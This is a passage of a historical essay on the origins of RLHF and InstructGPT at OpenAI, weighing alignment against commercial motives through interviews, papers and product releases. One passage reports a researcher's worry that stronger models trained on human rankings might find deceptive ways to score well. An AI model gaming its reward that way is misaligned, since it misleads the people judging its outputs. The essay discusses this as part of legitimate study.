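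But the remark to Hao supports only the weaker claim that RLHF was *a* reason to want better language models. Even in the conversation published by Anthropic, another co-founder soon qualified the "whole reason" claim, adding that the safety team did the scaling work partly because forecasting AI trends would help people take the team, and safety, seriously. The reply was "Correct." This forecasting relied on scaling laws, formulas that relate a language model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Finding them means training models of many sizes, which does not require human feedback.

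Amodei's other accounts of how he came to believe in scaling start well before RLHF. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that he first noticed the pattern in speech recognition at Baidu, where his systems improved whenever he made them bigger and trained them longer. Shortly before OpenAI began, Ilya Sutskever, its future co-founder and research director, told him that models "just want to learn". Amodei then saw the same pattern in other fields. Radford's first GPT convinced him that it held for language, because a model trained to predict text could do many other tasks after a little further training. He gave a similar history to Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, and said that Sutskever may have been the first to hold such views. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, Amodei said that GPT-3's ability to write simple Python programs had persuaded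 him that further scaling would make models good at reasoning.

These interviewers asked why he believed scaling would work, not what he wanted the larger models for. He could have both expected scaling to produce general intelligence and wanted to use RLHF to align the result. Still, the interviews show that he had a strong interest in scaling that didn't depend on RLHF. He also told Patel that in 2020 he had wondered whether adding reinforcement learning might be more efficient than further scaling. He was considering reinforcement learning there as a way to make models more capable, which reverses the account he gave at Anthropic, where capable models were a means of doing RLHF.

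The safety team didn't use OpenAI's largest models in its RLHF experiments, which is some evidence that OpenAI hadn't built them for RLHF. In 2019 the team used a version of GPT-2 about half the size of the largest one, and in 2020 it stopped at 6.7 billion parameters, although GPT-3 had 175 billion. There were practical reasons to use smaller models, since reinforcement learning was already slow at 6.7 billion parameters and researchers usually try a method on smaller models first. The team might also have wanted GPT-3 for harder work later. But a model with 1.3 billion parameters had turned out to be capable enough for RLHF on summaries, so the RLHF under way in 2020 can't explain GPT-3's size.

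Ziegler's 2018 interview also casts doubt on the idea that OpenAI built the models for the safety team. He told Wiblin and Harris that most of OpenAI was trying to push AI forward and that the safety team was "trying to harness that". He was new and may not have known what Amodei intended. According to Hao, safety researchers also did much of the scaling of GPT-2, so the two groups were less separate than Ziegler suggested.

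### Other reasons for GPT-2 and GPT-3

Before RLHF had worked on any task, Radford and Sutskever were already interested in what language models could learn. In April 2017, two months before the Atari results, they and Rafal Jozefowicz published *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. The first GPT continued this line of research, and Amodei then took it up. The language models he wanted for RLHF existed because others had pursued them for scientific reasons.

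OpenAI also needed money. According to Hao, by early 2019 most of Microsoft's executives favored investing in OpenAI, but Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, was unconvinced. OpenAI's systems for playing video games and controlling a robotic hand hadn't impressed him. He wanted an AI system that could read books, grasp scientific concepts and answer questions about them. GPT-2 could do some basic summarizing and answer questions to a limited extent, and some researchers thought that a larger version, trained on more data and on tasks closer to what Gates wanted, might persuade him. In April 2019 a small group flew to Seattle to show it to him. Gates was persuaded just enough for the deal to go through, and Microsoft invested its $1 billion that July.

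OpenAI had already announced GPT-2 in February, so the demonstration can't explain why it built that model. The demonstration does show that OpenAI's leaders had a financial reason to value larger language models more than a year before they sold access to one. Summarizing was also among the safety team's tasks, but that is weak evidence that RLHF contributed to the pitch to Gates. Hao attributes the improvement to more scale and training on suitable tasks, and the summaries that the safety team published that September mostly consisted of copied sentences.

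Microsoft's investment also brought a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia processors, and Hao reports that Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3. Many colleagues doubted that it would work or preferred to scale more gradually, but the other leaders backed him. Hao writes that Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted, in her words, "the biggest swing possible". None of the reasons she gives depends on human feedback.

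According to Hao, Amodei made a different safety argument for GPT-3. He argued that larger language models might be dangerous, so OpenAI should build them as fast as possible and not release them right away. A lead over less careful competitors would give OpenAI time to make the models safe. RLHF might be one way to use that time, but the argument would be much the same with any other safety technique.

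The difference in resources was enormous. Ten thousand processors could in principle do 320 GPU-days of work in about 46 minutes, if they were as fast as the ones the safety team used. An executive who saw GPT-3 mainly as a basis for RLHF would have been devoting far more computing power to GPT-3 than to anything built on it. That is possible, since a small experiment may require a large instrument, but Brockman, Altman and Sutskever had other uses for GPT-3.

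Amodei also has an interest in how people remember this period. He left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues. Fortune (2023) called the company a huge competitor to OpenAI, with billions in funding from Google, Salesforce and Amazon. Anthropic also builds large models, which it justifies partly by saying that safety research needs them. In Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), he said that the founders had already been betting on "scaling plus safety" at OpenAI, and he compared large models to infrastructure they needed for the things they really cared about. If GPT-2 and GPT-3 were only a means to RLHF, Anthropic's founders have pursued a single safety strategy from the beginning. This account also connects Amodei's two best-known achievements, since his website credits him with leading the development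 of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with co-inventing RLHF.

On the other hand, the claim is partly unflattering, because critics who think GPT-3 started a dangerous race can cite it as an admission that people worried about safety helped start it. The earlier remark to Hao also makes it likely that Amodei did want better language models for RLHF, most clearly in the case of GPT-2. But his word "whole" is an overstatement, because his reasons also included forecasting and the wish for a lead, and the other leaders seem to have paid for GPT-3 almost entirely for reasons other than RLHF.

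### Before and after the API

The 2017 prototype, Irving's team and the 2019 paper all came before OpenAI had a product, so customers can't have prompted them. By 2019 the company had investors to satisfy, but the team had set its direction in 2018.

It is harder to tell whether the 2020 paper was motivated by alignment research or product development. Stiennon and colleagues submitted it on September 2, less than three months after the API opened. The work took thousands of hours of labeling, so it had almost certainly begun before the launch, and the 2019 paper had already announced the plan to collect judgments in batches. But product development may well have been a motive in the later stages, because OpenAI had mentioned human feedback in its API announcement that June, and the team probably knew this as it finished the project.

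Christiano wrote in 2023 that the paper polished the earlier result until it "seemed to be production-ready". He was describing how reliable the method had become. Labelers and researchers now agreed on what made a good summary, the model no longer relied on copying, and the software no longer had to collect judgments and train at the same time. He can't have meant that the summarizers were ready to sell, because Stiennon and colleagues warned that the Reddit posts contained offensive and biased content and recommended a thorough study of the possible harms before anyone used the models in "user-facing applications".

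The phrase also doesn't show that the team had been aiming at production. Christiano used it more than two years later, when he knew the method had gone into a product. His plans for supervising stronger systems needed a reliable basic method as much as any product did. In his account, some team members began trying to apply the results in production after the paper, which soon led to a proposal to use RLHF on GPT-3 itself.

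## The GPT-3 API and the start of InstructGPT, 2020–2021

When OpenAI opened the API in June 2020, its customers got the base version of GPT-3, which often didn't follow their instructions. In an example OpenAI later published, the prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences". GPT-3 responded only with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution, much as a list of exercises on a web page would continue.

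Developers got around this by writing prompts whose natural continuation was the answer they wanted. Long Ouyang, a researcher on OpenAI's alignment team, described how to get a summary in *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an interview published by the software company Arize. The developer pasted in a few articles, each followed by its summary, and then the new article followed by "tldr". Internet users write this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before the short version of a long post, so GPT-3 would probably continue with a summary. The developer had to send the examples again with every request, because the model kept nothing between requests.

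Good prompts for GPT-3 were hard to find. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest between two members of the project, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida. Each spent an hour looking for text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions when placed before a user's request. Almeida won because his text earned GPT-3 the highest score from their reward model. His text improved GPT-3's answers considerably, but most customers had neither a reward model nor as much experience with language models.

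Ouyang told an audience at Scale AI, which supplied some of the project's labelers, that making the original models reliable enough for commercial use took "a surprising amount of work" and was sometimes impossible (Andresen, 2022, *OpenAI's InstructGPT*). GPT-3 also made things up and could produce sexist, racist and Islamophobic text (Kahn, 2022, *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*).

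These problems made GPT-3 a defective product for customers, but they also gave alignment researchers a good example of what they were studying. The prompt tricks showed that GPT-3 could often do a task that it failed to do when someone simply asked. Ouyang and colleagues called its training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next piece of text is different from following a user's instructions. Earlier examples, such as the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object, had come from researchers' own experiments, while this one came from a model that people were paying to use.

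### Who proposed the project

Ouyang told Arize that the alignment team had been working on its method for a while "with slightly different motivations". Right after the API opened, some members thought of applying the method to the model OpenAI was now serving to the public. Lowe, who later led the project, added that Christiano, then the team's manager, wrote the original proposal in a Google Doc.

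In Andresen's slightly different version, a member of Ouyang's team suggested a more user-friendly way to work with the models shortly before OpenAI launched the API. The difference of a few weeks matters little, since the team would have known the launch was coming. But both versions come from Ouyang, more than two years later, so they aren't independent evidence that the idea came from the alignment team.

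But other evidence supports him. Christiano also recalled that members of his team began applying their summarization results in production, and that this effort became a separate team, eventually led by Lowe. Lowe had little reason to credit the proposal to someone who had left the company. Ouyang and colleagues also listed Christiano as a main author of their 2022 paper, a year after he had left. Ouyang, Lowe, Christiano and Jeff Wu, another main author, had all worked on the summarization paper, which they submitted in September 2020. The proposal therefore probably dates from when they were still finishing that research.

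The API's launch announcement mentioned human feedback, so someone at OpenAI had connected the method with the product by then. That person could have been a member of the alignment team or someone on the product side who knew of its work. The mention doesn't show that the company had asked the team to build anything.

Christiano's proposal isn't public, so his reasons at the time are uncertain. He later argued that researchers learn more about where a basic alignment method fails by building it than by arguing about it, and GPT-3's customers offered a much wider range of tasks than Reddit posts did. That would be reason enough to do the project as alignment research. But he must also have known that a model would be easier to sell if it did what customers asked.

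Ouyang's remark about "slightly different motivations" suggests that the team's purpose changed somewhat. He explained that alignment researchers were generally trying to bring models in line with what people wanted, and that the models sometimes got better "as a side effect". But he described the overall goal of InstructGPT as training the model "to be a useful assistant or a useful tool".

### Short-term and longer-term alignment

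Lowe told Arize that alignment could be defined as getting AI systems to optimize what their developers actually want them to optimize. He said OpenAI now had a short-term alignment team that tried to make current language models useful, truthful and less harmful. Other researchers worked on longer-term problems, including scalable oversight, which he called scalable supervision.

By Lowe's definition, almost any improvement that a customer would notice could count as alignment. He suggested that companies adapting a model to their own needs were aligning it "for a very specific use case". The name of his team is therefore weak evidence of why OpenAI paid for its work. A team making current models more helpful would have had much the same tasks whether its managers cared about long-term safety or sales.

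Ouyang and Lowe shared the older concerns, though. Ouyang expected that models would soon review programmers' code, and that contractors might take a very long time to judge such reviews or be unable to judge them at all, in which case people would need other AI systems to help them. Lowe pointed out that a model trained on human rankings is trained to produce answers that sound good to people. He thought more powerful models might find deceptive ways to score well, though he didn't believe they had reached that point. Christiano had given the same reasons for wanting to go beyond RLHF.

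Christiano recalled that part of his team had also begun studying tasks where people needed help from AI systems. This work led to a model that could summarize whole books, which OpenAI announced in September 2021. OpenAI was therefore funding both kinds of research while it developed InstructGPT, although a model that summarizes books could also have commercial uses.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who later led the creation of ChatGPT, described the instruction models without mentioning alignment. He told Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024) that base models were hard to prompt because they "basically do autocomplete". He said people at OpenAI were working on "making them easier to prompt", so that a user who wrote a question would get an answer instead of more questions. Schulman was describing the same failure as in the Moon example, but as a problem of convenience.

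Schulman co-wrote the 2022 paper, so he was in a good position to know about the project. But he isn't one of the paper's main authors, and he told Patel that he and his team had changed direction only after GPT-3. Patel had also asked him how ChatGPT came about, so it was natural for him to answer with a history of products. His answer is good evidence of what the instruction models were for, but it doesn't contradict Ouyang's account of why the alignment team had developed the method.

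Schulman also said that instruction following was OpenAI's "flagship RL effort" because the models trained for it were going into production. He was talking about the summer of 2022, when these models had been the default on the API for months. His remark explains why the company valued the work by then, but not why it began two years earlier.

### The first version

Customers rarely sent instructions to GPT-3 through the API, presumably because they had learned that it didn't follow them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked labelers to write the first prompts instead of collecting them from the API. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several worked examples, and others were based on uses people had described when they applied to join the API waiting list.

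Labelers also wrote good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. OpenAI released the resulting models as a beta in January 2021. Customers who tried these models did send instructions, which the team could use to train later versions.

The team's use of the waiting list shows that it had customers in mind from the first version. In 2017 and 2019, it had chosen Atari games and happy endings for book passages, which no customer had requested. The new tasks are weaker evidence of an alignment motive than the old ones, but they don't rule one out. Ouyang and colleagues defined their aim as getting models to act according to users' intentions, and people who wanted access to GPT-3 were an obvious group to learn those intentions from.

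The first InstructGPT models used only supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF. By January 2021, OpenAI had used this cheaper method to make GPT-3 follow instructions and had made the resulting models available to customers. The team still spent another year on RLHF, but this suggests a motive other than sales only if the cheaper models would have satisfied customers.

Ouyang and Lowe gave technical reasons that would also make sense for a product. Lowe told Arize that if a model is bad at summaries, having people rank several bad ones isn't very useful. He preferred to train it on good examples first and then use rankings for finer adjustments. By this reasoning, the supervised models were a normal first stage, not a rival to RLHF. Ouyang told Andresen's audience that reinforcement learning had shown "signs of life" early on, after which the team put much more effort into it. The team may have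 continued because it expected RLHF to give customers a better model, because it wanted to study the method, or both.

### The departures of 2020 and 2021

The beta appeared while several of the people behind OpenAI's safety research were leaving.

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | OpenAI opened the API. At about this time, alignment researchers had the idea for InstructGPT. |
| September 2020 | The alignment team submitted its paper on summarization. |
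| December 2020 | OpenAI announced that Amodei was leaving and gave Murati charge of research, product and partnerships. |
| January 2021 | The first InstructGPT models entered beta. |
| Early 2021 | Christiano left, and Leike took over the alignment team. |
| 2021 | Amodei and other former employees founded Anthropic. |

OpenAI (2020) announced on December 29 that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on product development and more on research. Commenters on the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* listed others who had left around the same time, including Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Daniela Amodei and Amanda Askell, who had worked on InstructGPT. In *The inside story of ChatGPT*, Kahn (2023) reported that about a dozen people, many of whom had worked on AI safety, left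 to form Anthropic.

Some former employees told Kahn that OpenAI's growing commercial focus had contributed to the split. They meant the company's general direction, and there is no evidence that anyone left because InstructGPT had turned alignment research into a product. Christiano, who had proposed the project, left to return to theoretical work and founded the Alignment Research Center instead of joining Anthropic.

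His successor's background is some evidence that OpenAI's leaders wanted more than product improvements from the alignment team. Leike had co-written the 2017 paper on RLHF and, at DeepMind, had proposed a long-term research program based on reward models. Leaders who wanted only product improvements could have put an engineer or a product manager in charge. But Leike was also one of the people best qualified to make RLHF work, so hiring him would have made sense for the product too.

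The December announcement makes the leadership's motives harder to separate. OpenAI said it wanted to integrate research, product and safety more closely, and it put Murati in charge of both research and product. Altman called making AI safer "a key part of Mira's new role". Murati said the company was beginning to understand how to align its models with human preferences. She wanted to use the models to improve existing products and create new ones, which she said would give OpenAI experience with safe deployment. She also promised research "independent of our immediate product goals". InstructGPT fitted this plan and reached customers within weeks, but OpenAI didn't mention it in the announcement.

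### Signs of commercial demand

OpenAI had trouble finding a product. Peter Welinder, its vice president of product and partnerships, described the search in an interview summarized in *Fireside Chat with Peter Welinder* (Karayev, 2023). His team considered translation systems, writing assistants and chatbots before it settled on an API that would let other companies build the products. The team demonstrated the API to hundreds of companies and eventually found 10 launch partners. Other companies may have held back because GPT-3 was hard to use, or for other reasons, such as the service being new.

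Customers wanted the instruction models once they could try them. Leike told VentureBeat (*OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*) that about half of the API's traffic already went through InstructGPT before OpenAI made it the default in January 2022. Customers had to choose it over the original GPT-3, so this is better evidence of demand than praise from OpenAI's staff. But the demand was for models that followed instructions, not for RLHF in particular. The first beta models had used only supervised fine-tuning, and *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reports, based on OpenAI's own documentation, that two later models sold as InstructGPT hadn't used RLHF as the InstructGPT paper described it.

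When the InstructGPT models became the default, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told VentureBeat that "from a simple market perspective" the safer, more aligned models were doing much better. He was describing their commercial success by then, which was not necessarily why OpenAI had funded the work.

The API didn't bring in much money. According to documents seen by Kahn, projected revenue for the whole company in 2022 was just under $30 million, compared with $416 million in costs for computing and data. Even if InstructGPT had doubled that revenue, the extra money would have covered only about 7 percent of those costs. OpenAI's leaders probably didn't expect better instruction following to pay for the company's research any time soon.

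But they may have wanted to show that GPT-3 could become a real business. Sutskever told Kahn that the relationship with Microsoft had created an "expectation that we do need to make some kind of a useful product". Former employees said that pressure to concentrate on language models grew after Microsoft's first investment, partly because these models had immediate commercial uses. One, speaking anonymously, accused Altman and Brockman of using safety as "a fig leaf for business concerns", though the example Kahn reported was OpenAI's decision to widen access to its image generator DALL-E 2, not InstructGPT. But Brockman told Kahn that the partnership let OpenAI earn revenue while staying less commercially focused than it would otherwise have to be.

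In *ChatGPT, One year anniversary reflections* (Kelton and Hyatt), Fraser Kelton, OpenAI's former head of product, recalled that research and product development were separate organizations with separate plans, and that researchers tossed finished work "over the fence". He said people from the two sides first worked together as one team on ChatGPT, in 2022. His account makes it less likely that the product side directly ordered the work on InstructGPT. If he is right, InstructGPT began as a research project that the product organization later received.

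The alignment team and the product organization can't have been completely separate, because Kelton and Welinder both co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. They may have helped with access to customers or with the release, which wouldn't mean that they had commissioned the research. Kelton also said that an AI assistant had been part of the product plan from the start. The product organization therefore shared the goal that Ouyang gave for InstructGPT, and it had good reason to welcome the project when the alignment team offered it.

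No public record shows that OpenAI's leaders ordered or funded InstructGPT to increase sales, and no record from the time shows that they approved it for the sake of long-term alignment. Altman, Brockman and Murati all talked about products and safety in general terms, but in the statements described here they did not explain why they gave this project staff and computing power.

The best-supported account of 2020 and 2021 is that the idea for InstructGPT came from the alignment team, and the API prompted the team to pursue it. The team already had the method and people who knew how to use it, and it had planned to extend human feedback to harder tasks before there was an API. The API gave it a widely used model that plainly failed to do what people asked, and customers whose requests it could train on. Without the API, the team would probably have kept working on RLHF, but it would have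 had much less reason to choose a general-purpose assistant as its next project.

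## What InstructGPT was trained on, measured by and shipped as, 2022

OpenAI announced InstructGPT on January 27, 2022, and Ouyang and colleagues described it at length in their paper. Both texts call the work alignment research, as one would expect from OpenAI's alignment team. That label is weaker evidence of the team's purpose than its choices about whose requests to train on and which results to count as success.

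### Training on customers' requests

Most of the training prompts came from API users. OpenAI said in a footnote that it took these only from requests made to the January 2021 beta through the Playground, a web page for trying out models. They therefore reflect what people typed while experimenting, which may differ from what finished applications sent. For testing, the team used prompts from customers whose requests it had kept out of training.

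About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, did the labeling. The three stages were the ones described earlier for the Moon example:

| Stage | Training prompts | Source of prompts | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 | API and labelers | Writing a good answer |
| Reward model | 33,000 | API and labelers | Ranking 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | API only | None |

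Labelers ranked several answers at once because this produced comparisons faster than judging one pair at a time. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts yielded somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. For a prompt with K answers, the reward model's loss is the average over all the pairs:

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

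Without the fraction in front, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

Training InstructGPT took little computing compared with GPT-3, which had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work by a machine that does a quadrillion calculations per second. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning version took 60, about 1.6 percent of the GPT-3 figure. An executive could have approved that amount for almost any reason. But RLHF used about 12 times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning and also needed the rankings, so the team must have believed it would add something that fine-tuning alone did not.

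### What improved and what didn't

In the main test, labelers compared different models' answers to customers' prompts. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. In 2020, a small model had already beaten a larger one at summarizing Reddit posts, but this result covered the whole range of customers' requests. The smaller InstructGPT model also needs only about 1 percent as much computing as GPT-3 to write an answer.

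The other results were more mixed:

| Measure | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Labelers' preference, both models at 175 billion parameters | Preferred 85% of the time |
| The same, with a prompt that helped GPT-3 follow instructions | Preferred 71% of the time |
| Made-up facts in tasks such as summarizing a given text | 21%, against 41% for GPT-3 |
| Truthful and informative answers on the test TruthfulQA | Small improvement, except in the smallest model |
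| Toxic text when asked to be respectful | About 25% less |
| Toxic text without that request | No improvement |
| Bias on the tests Winogender and CrowS-Pairs | No significant improvement |
| Sexual or violent content, insults to protected groups, encouragement of abuse | No significant improvement, with equally low rates for both |

InstructGPT improved most on what a customer would notice first. Made-up facts matter to customers too, since a business can't use a summary that contains them. The measures of harm hardly changed, and one got worse. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size, because it followed instructions better.

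This pattern doesn't show what the team wanted, because a team can try to reduce harm and fail. The InstructGPT team also tested supervised fine-tuning by itself, using answers that contractors wrote for the purpose, which Stiennon and colleagues had not done in 2020. Labelers preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3 with a good prompt, but liked the RLHF models' answers more. This gave OpenAI evidence that RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning, the obvious cheaper method, on customers' requests.

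The comparison still favored RLHF somewhat, because the RLHF models were trained on all the written answers and the rankings, while the supervised model was trained only on the written answers. Ouyang and colleagues didn't report what would have happened if the labelers had used the time they spent ranking to write more examples.

### Helpfulness first

The clearest sign of product development in InstructGPT's design is the use of customers' requests as the main test. The researchers also had labelers mark whether an answer would be inappropriate for a customer assistant. They counted this as a measure of harm because they reasoned that harm depends on where people use a model, but the setting they had in mind was a business talking to its customers.

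For some requests, being helpful conflicted with being truthful or harmless. The labelers' rule was to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of how five companies documented the alignment of their models.

If a user asked for a fake review of a restaurant they had never visited, a labeler producing training data would rank a convincing review above a refusal. A labeler doing the final evaluation could mark the same review down, but the model would already have learned to write it, since only the first labeler's ranking affects training.

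This is one of the few places where the two aims conflicted, and the team chose the one that customers would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the result, writing that the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm.

Putting helpfulness first is also consistent with an alignment motive. Christiano defines alignment by whether a system tries to do what people want, which would include writing a fake review for someone who asks for one. A researcher with that definition could prioritize helpfulness for non-commercial reasons and leave harmful requests to other safeguards. OpenAI named some of these safeguards. It reviewed applications before they went live, offered filters for unsafe text and monitored the API for misuse. It also described reliable refusal as an open research problem. Scale AI (2022), reporting on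 a talk by Ouyang, called safety a particular focus for the team and said that improving harmlessness would probably take more human feedback.

The reply is partly fair, but the team defined alignment more broadly than Christiano did. It called a model aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, and in training it put the most emphasis on helpfulness, the easiest of the three to sell. Chalkidis complains more generally that AI developers often use "values" for what are mostly narrow objectives of a service. The labeling rule for InstructGPT's training data fits that description well, although publishing a rule at all was unusual. Chalkidis found that developers rarely specify which objective takes priority when they conflict.

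The author list is weaker evidence of a commercial purpose. It marks nine of the paper's 20 authors as primary. Kelton and Welinder, from the product side, are not among the nine, and a note calls the paper a joint project of the alignment team.

### Tests that a product didn't need

Other parts of the design are hard to explain by a commercial motive. The team chose its labelers partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and their ability to spot harmful text. It then worried that it had trained the model to please only those people, so it ran two experiments. In one, it hired a second group of labelers who had not taken the screening test or produced any training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. In the other, reward models trained on some labelers' choices predicted the other labelers' choices well.

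A company might run such checks to make sure that its product will please people other than its roughly 40 labelers, but it would have less reason to tell customers how little the checks proved. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the labelers and the researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. OpenAI's announcement added that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target. For example, OpenAI thought that a minority group's preferences should count for more when a text mainly affects that group.

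These questions concern fairness in models already on sale. No experiment in the paper addresses Christiano's older worry about systems that nobody can check, since labelers could judge every answer they saw. The section on lessons for alignment research comes closest, where the team defended working on present systems instead of "focusing abstractly" on future ones, arguing that this quickly shows which techniques work.

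One of the InstructGPT paper's lessons bears on how to supervise stronger models. Almost all the training data was in English and very little of it involved code, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. This excited the researchers because it is too expensive for people to supervise a model on every task it will perform. If instruction-following carries over to tasks that weren't supervised, it might also carry over to tasks that are too hard to supervise. Following instructions in French is very different from designing a bridge, though, and the team had only tried some examples, without measuring how often the ability carried over. A product team would have reported the same finding as support for more languages, but the reason the researchers gave for caring about it came from alignment research.

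"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" also concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was, for the time being, more cost-effective than training larger ones, because RLHF had improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in size. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted either a larger alignment budget or a better product for less money could use that argument.

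### The alignment tax

InstructGPT's training lowered its scores on some academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. OpenAI attributed the losses to training only on customers' tasks. More than half of those tasks were open-ended writing, and a model can lose skills that its training rarely rewards.

If that explanation is right, "alignment tax" is a slightly misleading name, because a company with no interest in alignment might have seen the same performance losses if it had trained GPT-3 on the same requests.

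The remedy was to keep reminding the model of its original training. During reinforcement learning, the team mixed in a small fraction of the text that GPT-3 had first learned from. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as an extra term in the quantity that training tries to increase. In the notation used earlier:

objective = average over prompts of [r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ · average over original text of [log π_RL(z)]

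The first part of the formula is the reward with its penalty, as in the summarization work. The second part rises when the model gives a higher probability to z, a passage from GPT-3's original training data. The number γ sets the weight of the second part, and when γ is zero, the formula describes ordinary RLHF.

Suppose a change to the model would raise the average reward by 0.5 but halve the probability of a typical passage of original text. Halving a probability lowers its logarithm by about 0.69. With γ at 1, that drop outweighs the gain in reward, so training discourages the change. With γ at 0, the drop isn't counted, so training encourages the change even though it makes the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

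The mixture removed most of the losses, and the new model did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2. Using a larger β, which holds the model closer to the supervised version, worked less well than the mixture.

Adding the original training text hardly changed labelers' preferences on the requests the team had collected from customers, so pleasing those customers can't have been the immediate reason for adding it. OpenAI's stated reason was that people would be less likely to adopt a technique with a high alignment tax.

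Adoption could mean that other laboratories take up the technique, or that customers choose the aligned model over the unaligned one. Christiano had made the argument about other laboratories in 2018, so the team didn't invent this reasoning to justify a product. But if an alignment team accepts it, almost any improvement that makes its model more attractive also has a safety purpose.

A safety measure that customers disliked, such as refusing harmful requests, would have been a better test of OpenAI's motive, but in January 2022 the team had not yet trained its models to refuse reliably. The performance losses from RLHF that the team did measure were mostly on academic tests, and accepting them would have lost OpenAI few sales.

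### Instruction following without alignment research

Two other projects taught language models to follow instructions in 2021: FLAN, from Google, and T0, from a large group of academic and industry researchers. Both rewrote entries from existing academic datasets as instructions. A film review labeled "positive", for example, became a request to say whether the reviewer liked the film, with the label as the right answer. The models then learned by supervised training, with no rankings, reward model or reinforcement learning.

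The titles of both papers refer to "zero-shot" learning, which means doing a task without seeing examples of it in the prompt. Their researchers were trying to make models do more tasks, which is capabilities research, and ended up with models that follow instructions. So building such a model is very weak evidence that OpenAI was doing alignment research. Customers would probably also have got similar models before long if OpenAI had never had an alignment team, although OpenAI's first beta came out months before either paper.

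OpenAI also tested whether these cheaper datasets would have been enough for its purposes. Ouyang and colleagues trained the full-sized GPT-3 on about a million examples from each and had labelers rate the answers to customers' prompts on a scale of 1 to 7. The FLAN and T0 versions did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, but worse than the supervised model trained on 13,000 prompts. Labelers significantly preferred InstructGPT to those two versions.

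So 13,000 examples of the right kind served these customers better than a million academic ones. The researchers thought this was partly because academic datasets favor tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. But OpenAI set the conditions of the comparison. The prompts came from its customers, the judges were its labelers, and the team used its own reward model to pick the best version of each rival model. FLAN and T0 were built for other tests, on which they might have scored higher.

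On the question of motive, the result rules out only the cheapest alternative. A company that wanted satisfied customers had good reason to pay people to write answers. OpenAI's choice of what to sell is relevant to whether it also had to pay for reinforcement learning.

### The models that customers got

When OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API in January 2022, it gave customers "updated versions" of the models in the paper. A footnote to the announcement said these were trained on the same human feedback, with a "similar but slightly different" method that OpenAI promised to describe later.

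It did so near the end of the year, in a list of its models for researchers. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the entries for the two best-known ones, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Together with the other releases they make up this sequence:

| Model | Available from | Training after the base model |
|---|---|---|
| First InstructGPT models | January 2021 | Imitating answers written by labelers |
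| text-davinci-001 | January 2022, as the default | Imitating labelers' answers and top-rated model answers |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | The same, on a newer base model |
| text-davinci-003 | November 28, 2022 | Reinforcement learning with a reward model |

OpenAI called the method in the middle two rows FeedME. Labelers scored models' answers from 1 to 7, and OpenAI trained the new model to imitate the answers that scored 7, along with answers written by people. If five replies to the Moon prompt scored 7, 7, 6, 4 and 2, FeedME would use the two 7s and discard the rest. RLHF would also use the labelers' preference for the 4 over the 2, and its reward model could then score replies that no labeler had seen.

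FeedME isn't RLHF as OpenAI defined it in its paper, with a reward model and PPO. Some people count it as a kind of reinforcement learning because the model is trained on its own outputs, selected by reward. Others object that the model only copies a fixed set of good answers, so the training gives it no incentive to do better than a typical top-rated answer.

Reinforcement learning may still have influenced the product indirectly. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a commenter reports asking Leike which models had written the top-rated answers. Leike said they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. He didn't specify how those earlier models had been trained, but if some had gone through RLHF, the later ones could have picked up its effects by imitating their answers.

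For ten months after the announcement, the default product used human feedback without reinforcement learning. OpenAI already had RLHF models that its labelers preferred to supervised ones, but it sold something simpler. OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement. FeedME may have been easier to repeat on a new base model, or have satisfied customers just as well as RLHF. The paper doesn't compare the two methods.

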